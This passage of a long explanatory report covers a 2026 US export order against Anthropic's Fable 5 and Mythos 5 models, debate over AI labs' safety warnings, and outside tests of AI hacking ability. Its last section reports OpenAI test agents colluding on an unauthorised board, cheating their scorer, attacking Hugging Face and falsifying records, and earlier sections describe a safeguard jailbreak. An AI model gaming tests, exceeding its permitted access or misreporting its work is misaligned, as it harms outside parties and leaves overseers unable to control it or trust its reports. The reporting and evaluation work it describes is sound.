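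Both provisions also apply only if Anthropic exported something. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, even inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's home country. It is less clear what a customer receives when they type a question into Fable 5. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review between them consider three possibilities.

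| What the export might be | Whom a control would affect | How well it fits the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Well, because the weights are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model |
| Particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who get those answers | Arguably, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, but Lutnick named no such items |
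| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Doubtfully, because a user sees neither the weights nor the code |

Lutnick's order depended on the broadest of these readings. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted that existing law covered it.

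Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with recovering source code from a finished program. Engineers can sometimes do that, slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

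Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek distil its models. A government lawyer defending the order would find those complaints far more useful than the company's statements about human extinction.

### "They got what they asked for"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises Anthropic, thought the order was bad policy, but also that the company "brought this on themselves to a considerable degree" by "overselling doom" and repeatedly calling for export controls. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, saw "some amount of Anthropic reaping what it has sowed", although he expected governments to start intervening like this anyway. Ingram quotes both in *The Anthropic AI danger chickens come home to roost*.

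According to AI Brief's *FT asks whether Anthropic talked itself into an export ban* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argue that the warnings helped create the conditions for the ban. LeCun dismissed the warnings in April, writing in a post quoted by Telecom Live, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." But he also opposed the ban and compared it to banning the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying in Paris, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." So he could accept that the warnings led to the ban while thinking both were mistaken.

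Sacks has long accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that suits it, but his account of the order is about the jailbreak. He wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". If that is right, the administration acted because Anthropic showed too little concern about the jailbreak that Friday.

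According to AI Brief, the Financial Times compared Anthropic's communications in 2026 with those of its main rival, OpenAI, and found that words related to risk, regulation or restriction were far more common in Anthropic's.

The finding fits the common impression that Anthropic talks about danger much more than OpenAI does. But a word count doesn't separate warnings from reassurances, since "low risk" and "extinction risk" each count once. Anthropic also spent much of the year fighting a "supply-chain risk" designation, so unless the newspaper removed those mentions, some of the counted words resulted from its trouble with the government and can't have caused it.

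Even a perfect count couldn't show why Lutnick acted. It compares only two companies, which also differ in their relations with the Pentagon and in what their models can do. Anthropic had used this sort of language for years, so its frequency doesn't explain why the order came on 12 June and not in April. OpenAI used such language much less often, but according to Fortune (2026), the administration also pressured it into limiting the release of its new GPT-5.6 model before the end of June.

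### Four possible causes

Officials didn't mention the warnings or act soon after an especially frightening one. They probably would have done one or the other if the warnings had prompted the order. The most frightening disclosure was in April, and the NSA responded by using the model. In June, officials told reporters about a jailbreak and Anthropic's attitude. Mowshowitz quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who complained of a "lack of seriousness" and called the company "overly confident", which would be an odd complaint if the government were acting on the company's fears.

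The timing of the order fits the jailbreak report much better than it fits Anthropic's warnings. Jassy called on Thursday and the order came on Friday. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. A US official also said that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, and Lutnick lifted the controls once Anthropic had patched it. Kessler later insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Yet agencies in the same department had approved Fable 5 only days before, so something must have changed their evaluation, most likely the jailbreak.

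The jailbreak may not have justified the alarm. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It gave the one exploit demonstration to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's paper and wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it "should never have triggered an export control". She thought the researchers had shown the model doing ordinary defensive work.

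Moussouris got the paper from Anthropic and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The dozens of specialists who signed an open letter against the order were therefore mostly assessing what models in general can do. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. If they are right, the jailbreak was a poor reason for the order. It may still have caused the order, because officials act on what they believe at the time, and Bessent and Lutnick had less than a day to work out how serious the jailbreak was.

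Fear of what Mythos could do is another possible cause, and officials didn't need Anthropic's warnings to know what it could do. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, which KIRO 7 carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. In a joint exercise, Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The AP reported no link between the exercise and the order, but the exercise shows that parts of the government had seen the model's abilities for themselves.

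A government worried about capability should treat equally capable models alike. An administration official seemed to have this rule in mind. Nolan reports him saying that other models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first. Ten days after the order, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why OpenAI's model went ahead while Mythos 5 was under export controls.

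One benchmark is weak evidence that two models are equal, especially when it covers known flaws and Mythos is best known for finding new ones. The pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6 also suggests that officials applied some kind of threshold to other companies. Still, capability alone can't explain the date of the order, since Fable 5 was just as capable when Commerce's own agencies approved it.

There is plenty of evidence of political hostility toward Anthropic. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios, adding that some colleagues had wanted to give the company a chance when everyone else called it a bad actor. Hegseth wrote on X that "every passing day" proved he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Officials also objected to Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". When Axios (2026) asked Trump whether Anthropic or Amodei was a threat to national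 security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," and praised Amodei for responding quickly. He was judging Amodei's behavior and said nothing about what the model might do.

Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Hostility also can't explain why the same administration let Fable 5 launch on 9 June, or why it lifted the controls within three weeks. Hostility probably helps explain how harshly officials acted. OpenAI got a request and a staged release, while Anthropic got a confidential letter that led to all its customers losing access to two products. But OpenAI complied and Anthropic at first refused, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from dislike and how much from the refusal. Mowshowitz thought the order was indefensible, but he also thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and made its case afterwards.

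None of this quite explains why Lutnick included Mythos 5. It was available only to selected partners and already had fewer safeguards, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards made no difference to those partners. Suspected Chinese access would explain his decision better. Semafor could not find out how the White House had learned of such access or which organisation was involved, and Anthropic told Semafor that officials had never raised it in their talks (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). But the earlier threat of export controls was about the same worry, and that worry would also explain the choice of a legal tool aimed at foreigners.

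The jailbreak report most likely triggered the order. By then, officials already knew what Mythos could do, and some were worried about China. Bad relations then made it harder for either side to back down that afternoon. This account shows no sign that general warnings about extinction played a role.

Anthropic's caution about this particular model does help explain the export order. The company had said that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so a hole in those safeguards sounded dangerous. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* paraphrases a senior official as saying that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough "given the expectations set before the Fable 5 rollout". The safeguards also gave Amazon a bypass to report. Anthropic says GPT-5.5 will find the same flaws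 without one. If a less cautious company had released the same capability with fewer refusals, users could have asked for it directly, and there would have been no jailbreak to report.

### Causing an order and justifying one

A warning caused the order if officials would not have issued the order without it, but whether it justified the order depends on whether it gave them a good enough reason. Suppose a hotel puts up so many notices about fire that an inspector comes to look, and he closes the hotel because of a blocked exit. The notices helped to cause the closure, but only the blocked exit can justify it, so the inspector can't cite the notices instead if the exits turn out to be clear.

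In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic got exactly what it had requested, which is an argument about the order's justification rather than its cause. A few days before the order, Amodei had published an essay saying the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. He limited this to four kinds of risk, including cybersecurity, and asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Gyges goes through the passage clause by clause, arguing that the government blocked a model, Amazon was the third party, the risk was to cybersecurity, and the courts are there to protect Anthropic from favouritism.

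The argument is valid against anyone at Anthropic who objects to the government having such a power at all, but the company itself did not object to that. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

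Two of Gyges's clauses fit less well. Amazon reported a jailbreak, which isn't the same as assessing the model's risks as unacceptable. Kessler said such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic says researchers there later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The courts also offer less protection than Gyges assumes. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the judicial-review provisions that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency, and a letter that gives no reasons is hard to contest. Gyges himself thought the order was "probably at least somewhat" political or arbitrary.

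Anthropic's capability disclosures could justify more government action than Amodei's essay could. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. That is a reasonable reason to control who uses Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already doing. It is a weaker reason to withdraw Fable 5, because the government would also have to show that the jailbreak gave users those abilities. The Commerce Department has published no evidence that it did.

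## Are the warnings sincere or self-serving?

The June order took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, partly because Anthropic had described such models as dangerous. Many critics still think the company frightens people because it profits from doing so. Economists and lawyers have developed ways to judge speakers who benefit from being believed.

### How to listen to an interested speaker

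In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether they are true or false. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator doesn't know, and wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The lab wants them 0.1 stricter, because strict rules would hurt its rivals more than itself. If the regulator believed the lab's exact figures, the lab would always add 0.1, so the regulator can't believe them.

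Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can still be informative, but only in broad categories. Here the lab can credibly send at most two messages: "fairly safe" if the danger is below 0.3, and "dangerous" if it is above. A regulator who hears "dangerous" should set the rules at 0.65, midway between 0.3 and 1. If the lab wanted rules 0.25 stricter than the regulator did, the regulator could learn nothing from what the lab said.

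If the lab instead wants rules 0.1 laxer, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and a regulator who hears "dangerous" should set the rules at 0.85. The same warning indicates greater danger when it comes from a lab that would rather not give it.

In his 1973 work on job applicants, Michael Spence explained when a sacrifice is more convincing than talk. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find studying harder. A sacrifice is convincing evidence of a belief only if it would be too great for someone who doesn't hold that belief.

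Suppose withholding a model costs a lab $1 billion in sales and earns it a reputation for care worth $500 million. A lab that thought the model harmless would release it, while a lab that saw a 10% chance of $10 billion in damages would withhold it, so a regulator could tell the two apart. But if the reputation were worth $1.5 billion, both labs would withhold the model and the regulator couldn't tell which one thought it was dangerous.

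American courts apply a similar idea to hearsay. They usually exclude it, but they make an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine had confessed but said the drug belonged to someone else, which may have helped him. The Supreme Court limited the exception to the parts of a statement that damage the speaker.

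Anthropic's warnings also vary in how far they serve its interests. Its admission that four of its models broke into other organisations' systems is against its interest. A statement that advanced AI from any developer could kill everyone hurts its rivals about as much as it hurts Anthropic. The suggestion that such a technology needs unusually careful developers is close to an advertisement for the company.

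### What different motives would lead a company to do

Critics mostly allege four motives, and each should produce a different pattern of warnings.

| Reason for warning | Who would warn | When | To whom | How specifically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies with something to sell | Around launches and share sales | Customers and investors | Vivid about power, vague about faults |
| Regulatory capture | Market leaders | When lawmakers are considering rules | Lawmakers | Precise about rules that burden rivals |
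| Recruiting | Labs competing for researchers | All the time | Researchers | In terms of a mission |
| Legal cover | Lawyers | In filings and contracts | Investors and courts | Broad and conditional |
| Sincere belief | Anyone who finds the evidence convincing, including people with nothing to sell | When the evidence changes | Anyone who could help, in private as well as in public | As precisely as the evidence allows |

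### Advertising

Some good evidence supports the charge that the warnings are advertising. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a commercial during a World Cup quarter-final. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a burning house, surveillance footage of faces in a crowd, and a voice asking who will "hit the brakes if we need to", followed by a shot of a cemetery. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions." Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

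Anthropic does use fear to sell, but it advertises its own conscience more than Claude's power. Crilly (2026) similarly argues in *Security expert* that the company presents itself as the responsible one, which customers can trust when they can't trust OpenAI or xAI. Unlike a company boasting that its product is strong enough to end the world, a company with this motive has reason to exaggerate the danger of its competitors' models as well as its own.

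The timing fits the self-serving explanation less well, because the warnings are much older than the products. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the industry for the whole story of extinction, but notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in a 2014 book and that Stephen Hawking regularly repeated it, though neither was selling a chatbot. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. Altman, for example, gave them in early 2015, several months before he helped found OpenAI.

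Old warnings show that a belief didn't begin as a sales pitch, but the speaker may no longer hold it as strongly, and the company may have since started using it in its marketing.

Private statements are useful evidence of sincerity because speakers have less reason to perform for customers. In a May 2015 email, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Ten years later, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Amodei days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worried that without the right safeguards it could help someone make a bioweapon. They would have had no reason to send that message if they thought the danger was only a story for customers.

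### Regulatory capture

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to reach the market. In this analogy, the generics are open models, whose weights anyone can download. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made the same accusation in September, writing that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

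A company seeking regulatory capture would ask for rules that hurt others and resist rules that hurt itself. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists three state laws that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois. They require developers to disclose their safety practices. He also calls for a power to block unsafe models and for mandatory outside tests of every model above a certain amount of computing power, and says that taxes on "relevant companies" might one day pay for a basic income. In response to the charge of regulatory capture, he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose things that slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026).

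The computing threshold supports Amodei, since it spares the start-ups that an incumbent would most want to burden. The effect on open models fits his critics' view, but it is weak evidence of his motives, because he would propose much the same rule whether he wanted safety or a monopoly. Anthropic can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An honest safety regulator would therefore block powerful open models more often than closed ones.

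Companies' positions on actual bills are more revealing. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest ones. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including weaker enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei says he preferred disclosure laws in those years because nobody yet knew how to test for the risks, so early rules might have missed them.

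That explanation was reasonable for 2024, but it doesn't cover the federal bill that Anthropic drafted and that leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A large company would much rather comply with one moderate federal law than with dozens of state laws, so the draft is some of the better evidence for self-interest. Since then, Amodei has gone further in public. Around the start of December, he published principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That limit would affect the leading labs first.

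A subtler version of the charge is that the labs want to write their own safety standards while the government does nothing. Experts and former government evaluators made this charge in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In the same report, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction pushes aside present dangers such as the military use of AI to kill people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues more broadly that labs have used speculative risks and a supposed arms race with China to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, a decision that democracies normally leave to elected officials and regulators.

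This complaint can be right even if every warning is sincere. But it doesn't fully fit Anthropic on military matters, since the company fell out with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Recruiting and legal cover

Warnings of existential risk can help an AI lab recruit, because many of the best researchers want to work on the most important problem they can find. A lab that says it is responsibly handling the most dangerous technology in history has a strong pitch to them.

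The recruiting pitch works only on people who believe it, so a lab that recruits successfully this way fills up with sincere employees. They then say things that no recruiter would choose, as Coxon and Hubinger did in September. The AI Daily Brief reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Noahpinion noted that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that some people look for ulterior motives because they find the alternative, that the signers are sincere, disturbing. His word about his acquaintances is modest evidence, but a marketing plan would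 be hard to keep secret among more than a thousand people.

Legal cover explains the risk factors in the share prospectus, since investors can sue a company that hid a risk from them, but it explains little else. Outside securities law, a warning is more likely to create liability than to prevent it, so a lawyer looking for cover would never have approved Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) quotes a post by Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, in which she wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products.

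### What the warnings have cost

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from general release is the obvious candidate for a costly signal, and it is some evidence of sincerity. Computing power is scarce, though, and a lab that couldn't have served everyone loses less by serving a few. The announcement also made people want the model, and Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards, two months later. We would expect the same delay whether the company needed time to build safeguards or was building suspense. The decision would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published what it gave up.

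OpenAI has also accepted delays to its own models. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. A spokesperson later told the Associated Press that the company had paused training of its most advanced models.

Hostility from officials is a more serious harm, but it is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected it. The Pentagon punished Anthropic over contract terms, and the June order seems to have surprised the company, so neither episode shows that Anthropic had been willing to suffer for its warnings. Amodei's September forecast is better evidence, because it was his most alarming and he issued it when he already knew what this administration could do to his company.

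Individuals have sometimes risked more than companies. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would let former employees keep such shares. Coxon resigned seven weeks before Anthropic filed to go public. He may have kept the shares he had already earned, in which case he gave up only future pay.

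### Believing it and profiting from it

Ben Thompson rejected the choice between sincerity and cynicism in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in Stratechery during the June shutdown. He began by sympathizing with the cynics, asking why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that was doing what Anthropic said it wanted.

His answer starts with the labs' business incentives. Labs spend billions on models that competitors soon copy, so they need something harder to copy. They can get it by dealing directly with users instead of supplying other software companies, or by collecting data on how people use the models, which helps to train better ones. Labs also have an obvious interest in not helping their rivals.

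Thompson then reviews what Anthropic did in June. It began storing records of all Fable use for 30 days, even for business customers it had promised not to keep records on, and said it needed them to catch jailbreaks. Its short-lived plan to limit Fable secretly would have hindered people building competing models, and Anthropic justified the plan by saying that other developers might be less careful. He expects it to restrict outside software companies' access to its models too, again in the name of safety. Each step suits the business, and Anthropic sincerely gives a safety reason for it. The safety reasons work, he writes, because to Anthropic "they aren't justifications". He calls the fit between its principles and its profits "the most beautiful coincidence in the world", and compares the company to Apple, which presents its self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right.

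If Thompson is correct, showing that Anthropic profits from a warning does not show that it is lying. A sincere company can still judge badly, because people tend to examine a belief less carefully when they benefit from it, and a company full of people who share the belief may have nobody who examines it carefully. This is why Thompson fears Anthropic more than he would fear a cynical company.

He overreaches when he concludes that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building frontier models and wants "power over everything and everyone". Anthropic said the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it had supported laws that apply to itself. In all his examples, safety and profit favored the same choice, so we can't learn from them which one the company would put first. Its record is uneven in cases where the two conflicted. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep two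 restrictions, but it left Fable 5 running on 12 June when officials asked it to stop.

### Why don't they stop?

The most common charge of hypocrisy is that anyone who believed these warnings would stop building AI. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who proposed that nuclear power should expose people to a risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk in a decade comes to roughly 1 in 100 a year, which is a hundred times Starr's limit and applies to everyone on Earth.

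The labs reply that others would build the technology anyway. Fudan University summarises a report that supports them by arguing that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha gives Amodei's version of the argument, which is that a cautious lab at the frontier can set norms it couldn't set from outside.

A careful lab could reduce the risk of catastrophe by building AI itself. If the chance of catastrophe is 12% without the lab and 10% with it, the lab is right to stay, though both risks are terrible. But if its presence makes everyone race faster and raises the chance to 13%, it should leave. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and a company about to sell shares has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to believe that its presence lowers the risk.

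The excuse also gets weaker as a lab gets further ahead. Ojha credits Amodei with making the same arguments when OpenAI led, when Anthropic caught up and when Anthropic led. That consistency is good evidence that he believes them. But a company with a lead of several months could slow down for a while without being overtaken, whereas a company in last place can say that slowing down would achieve nothing. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive complained about it, and adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*".

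Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down. In January, he wrote that if companies in democratic countries slowed, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". By September, he wanted to slow immediately. He cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Changing his mind in response to new evidence is consistent with sincerity, but a cynic could attribute the change to the coming share sale.

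### The September calls and the antitrust suit

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed the same day, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis responded favourably. Altman's colleague Jakub Pachocki had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Such agreement between rivals is unusual, but each company would lose much less from a joint slowdown than from slowing alone, and might even save money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that an endless race costing billions may not be the best pitch to investors. The September calls are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a slowdown by one company would have been. Anthropic's main unconditional promise was to give outside evaluators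 the same access as employees. Altman then promised outside access too. Amodei likened this access to bank supervision, but Karpf objects that bank supervision works because the government can punish banks.

President Trump, by contrast, asked why the companies would want rules that, if strongly enforced, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to suspect them, but under the legal idea of a statement against interest, it would be a reason to believe them.

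Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that competition forces the labs to improve their products, so an agreement to improve them more slowly gives paying customers less for their money. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They say the coordination largely took place in public on 12 September. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they also allege it began to take shape months earlier.

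The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that showing rivals behaving alike isn't enough. Altman's post that he agreed with Amodei about pacing is more than most antitrust plaintiffs have at the start, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to a particular speed or date. Companies may legally lobby together for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that or to a request for an exemption from antitrust law. They also think the danger is real. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if the labs control safety through "private self-serving agreements".

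Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Critics who accuse the labs of hypocrisy tell them to slow down if they mean what they say. But a lab that slows alone may lose its place to a rival, and labs that agree to slow together may have to defend the agreement in court. Still, the law forbids only the agreement, so any of the four companies could have slowed down on its own.

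### Grading a new warning

Four questions help in assessing the next warning. They can be applied, for example, to Amodei's September forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

1. *What did the speaker expect to lose by it?* Amodei risked another fight with the administration, but he also stood to gain politically from looking responsible before a share sale. The cost was real and probably moderate.
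2. *How specific is it?* He named a kind of system, a harm (hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and a period. That is far better than "AI could end humanity", though he said only that he worried a swarm *could* have this ability.
3. *Does the speaker act on it, especially when acting is expensive?* Anthropic opened its doors to evaluators and pressed for binding rules. It also went ahead with its share sale, and it didn't announce a slowdown of its own alongside the essay.
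4. *Can someone else check it?* Evaluators inside the company can test whether its agents are getting close to this ability, provided that they may publish what they find. Everyone else can look again between March and September 2027.

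## Do outside tests and experts bear the warnings out?

Outsiders can check some of the companies' warnings. A claim that a model can break into computer networks is the easiest to test, because the attempt either works or fails. It is harder to find out whether AI systems will escape their developers' control or how much they are speeding up AI research, and nobody can run a test for human extinction.

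### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it in April. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

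A real attack strings dozens of such steps together, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents the computers that run industrial equipment.

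A month later AISI tested a newer version, which took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the improvement on the first network could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three or fewer times in ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more times about as often. The longer trend is clearer. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

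AISI's networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but couldn't say whether well-defended ones were at risk. The tests support Anthropic's warning about what a malicious user could do with the model. Because AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack, they aren't evidence that it would attack anyone unasked.

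Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares both claims with the public evidence. The claim about exploiting flaws holds up well. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, some scored by the companies, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it.

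The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But the programme also included up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The jailbreak that prompted the June export order mostly involved finding flaws, and Epoch was least sure that Mythos had a large lead in that skill.

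The most striking result came from cryptography. Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, that would leave an attacker with about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

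Anthropic had an interest in announcing this attack on HAWK, but cryptographers can check it because HAWK's design is published. HAWK's designers had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, but PostQuantum.com reports that they withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery exposed no one's messages.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did it to steal the solutions to the test. OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and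 collaboration*, came to a different view of the motive.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and within days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They organised large joint projects to fool the program that would score them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked.

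The agents had already worked out, within hours, how to produce the right answers by cheating. But hundreds of them attacked another company because they assumed that the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

Several details fit what people who fear loss of control have predicted. The agents pursued a passing score instead of the task their developers intended. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would benefit the group. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

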